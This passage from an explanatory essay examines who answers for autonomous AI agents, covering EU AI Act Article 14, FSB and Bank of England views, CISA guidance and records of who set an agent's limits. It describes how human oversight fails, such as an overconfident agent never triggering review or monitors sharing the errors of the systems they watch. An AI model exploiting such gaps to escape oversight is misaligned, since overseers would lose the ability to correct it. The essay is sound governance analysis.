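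A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. An Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but didn't predict her path correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and might have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road, so she bore some of the blame. Investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

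A reviewer who approves 2,000 requests in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. If one approval ruins a client, the log will contain the reviewer's name but probably not the name of the manager who set the workload. Robinhood puts its customers in a similar position by making them responsible for monitoring their agents.

For a few large decisions, such as raising a position limit, firms should give reviewers enough time, information and power to refuse, but this can't work for a stream of small orders.

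Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what most of them require. The policies can also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the vendor can blame that official for errors.

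Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both. Green wrote about governments. A private firm has no voters to consult, but its board or regulator could demand the same evidence. A good start would be results from tests that plant errors to see whether supervisors catch them.

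### Control without approval

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to keep people answerable without requiring them to approve each action. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, and set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
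- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A reactor's safety system can meet both conditions even though nobody approves its shutdowns. It responds to dangerous heat, which is what the engineers care about, and an engineer who understands the process chose its set point. The overnight trading agent fails the first condition even if its owner approves every sale. The owner wanted protection from a genuine fall in the market, but the agent responded to a false story and to price changes that its own sales had caused.

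A person can meet the second condition even though nobody fully understands a large language model, because they can understand a limit on the agent without being able to predict what the agent will do. Someone who caps its spending at $1 million knows the most it can spend, and can fairly answer for choosing that figure.

Deciding whose reasons count is harder when many owners' systems cause harm together. Many of Spain's power plants disconnected in 2025 for reasons their owners had, but no owner chose the combined result. A crash caused by 10,000 trading agents could happen the same way. Naming a responsible person at each firm would not make anyone answerable for the combined effect.

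### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to this second view than to the argument from responsibility. It requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 26 adds that whoever deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

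Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only when a remote biometric system identifies someone, and two people normally have to check the match. In all other cases, the ability to intervene is enough. That ability may not protect anyone from a cascade that takes eight seconds, although a regulator could argue that oversight too slow to stop it isn't effective.

The Act's coverage is patchy in the sectors where cascades are fastest:

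| Sector | Does Article 14 cover an agent? |
|---|---|
| Securities trading | Generally not, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading |
| Power grids | Yes, if the agent is a safety component in the supply of electricity |
| Chemical plants | Only in some cases, such as when it is a safety component of regulated pressure equipment that needs outside assessment |
| Computer operations | Only if it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure |

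The Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. An agent that schedules a grid's power may therefore fall outside Article 14, even though its mistakes could cause a blackout. Plant operators must also check the amended rules for machinery, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists as a special case.

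These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's language model might well count as such a change.

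### What financial authorities expect

Since the AI Act largely leaves trading out, financial authorities will have more influence over who answers for a trading agent. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything agents do. Existing rules were written without autonomous agents in mind, and Breeden suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. For payments, Breeden asked how users give consent to many transactions at once and who is liable when an agent makes a mistaken one.

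Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question for research, including Project Logos, and not as a proposed rule. Such guardrails would address the harm that no single firm can answer for, because a public authority would set the limit and answer for it. But a halt only for agents would be hard to build because exchanges can't always tell which orders come from agents, and a halt for everyone would also stop the people trying to buy.

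The FSB draft, open for comment until 22 July, similarly acknowledged that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. Besides in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision, it described a "human-in-command", who decides how much autonomy an agent gets and sets its guardrails. Firms could require approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. They would also investigate reviewers who approve everything. Under the draft, institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

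*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes a large bank where an agent monitors more than 80 million signals a day and proposes new rules for detecting fraud. People review each rule before the bank uses it. The agent now drives 75 percent of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 percent in a year, partly because of the system. Because people review the rules instead of the signals, which are too numerous to check, a person can read each proposed rule, test it on old transactions and answer for adopting it.

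Some respondents thought the draft was too weak. Shankar S, responding independently, objected that it didn't require oversight to be independent of the system being overseen. In one of the draft's examples, a person steps in when the AI reports low confidence, so an overconfident agent would never trigger human intervention. MSP Advisory, a consultancy, argued that wherever human monitoring failed, the FSB had relaxed the control instead of redesigning it. The consultancy wanted AI monitors whose errors are not correlated with those of the systems they watch.

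The final guidance of 15 October calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for approval. A trigger based on a transaction's value would partly answer Shankar S's objection, because it wouldn't depend on the agent's confidence. The practices are voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes, but supervisors may still ask a firm why it ignored them.

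### What security agencies advise for industry

Security agencies are more cautious about power grids and chemical plants. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide to using AI in the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advised that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment, and that people should stay involved in important decisions and remain responsible for safety. They also recommended failsafes that keep a plant running safely if the AI fails, and warned that operators who rely on AI may lose manual skills.

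Under this advice, a conventional safety system, which follows a fixed rule that engineers can test, can still shut down a reactor in an emergency without a person's approval. The agencies are concerned about handing that decision to a language model, whose behaviour is much harder to verify.

| Source | Approval before action | Ability to intervene | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only for remote biometric identification | Required, including a way to stop safely | The deployer assigns competent people with authority |
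| Breeden | Unrealistic for every action | Possibly through market-wide guardrails | New accountability frameworks may be needed |
| FSB | At risk-based triggers | Overrides and kill switches | Firms document who is responsible at each stage |
| Operational technology guidance | People involved in important decisions | Failsafes and fallback to other controls | People remain responsible for safety |

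None of them requires a person to approve everything. The existing trading rules also hold the people who control the limits responsible. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's chief executive to certify its controls, and RTS 6 requires a named member of staff to restart a strategy that has switched itself off.

### Records of who set the limits

A firm that lets an agent act without approval should be able to show who chose the agent's limits and why. An activity log isn't enough, because it records what the agent did but not who allowed it. The following record covers the spending limit from the earlier example.

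| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The limit and who set it | The head of trading risk capped spending at $1 million in 30 minutes on 4 March |
| The reasons | A supervisor may need 30 minutes to respond, and the firm can bear losing the whole amount |
| The evidence | Results of tests with false news, and an estimate of how few buyers trade overnight |
| Disagreements | The trading desk asked for $3 million, and the head of risk refused |
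| The system covered | The model version, instructions, tools and credentials in use that day |
| Changes | Who raised, lowered or suspended the limit, and when |
| The latest test | On 1 April, the broker's software blocked a trial order above the limit |

The entry on disagreements helps reveal a moral crumple zone. If the head of risk asked for a lower limit and a more senior manager overruled them, the senior manager should answer for the result. The firm should also store these records where the agent can't edit them.

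Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is far too short for the history of a limit. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 stemmed partly from a change the firm had made seven years earlier. A firm should keep the record of a limit's history for as long as the limit is in force and for several years afterwards. When the person who set the limit leaves, a successor should review it and either accept it in writing or change it, so that someone at the firm always answers for the limit the agent runs under.
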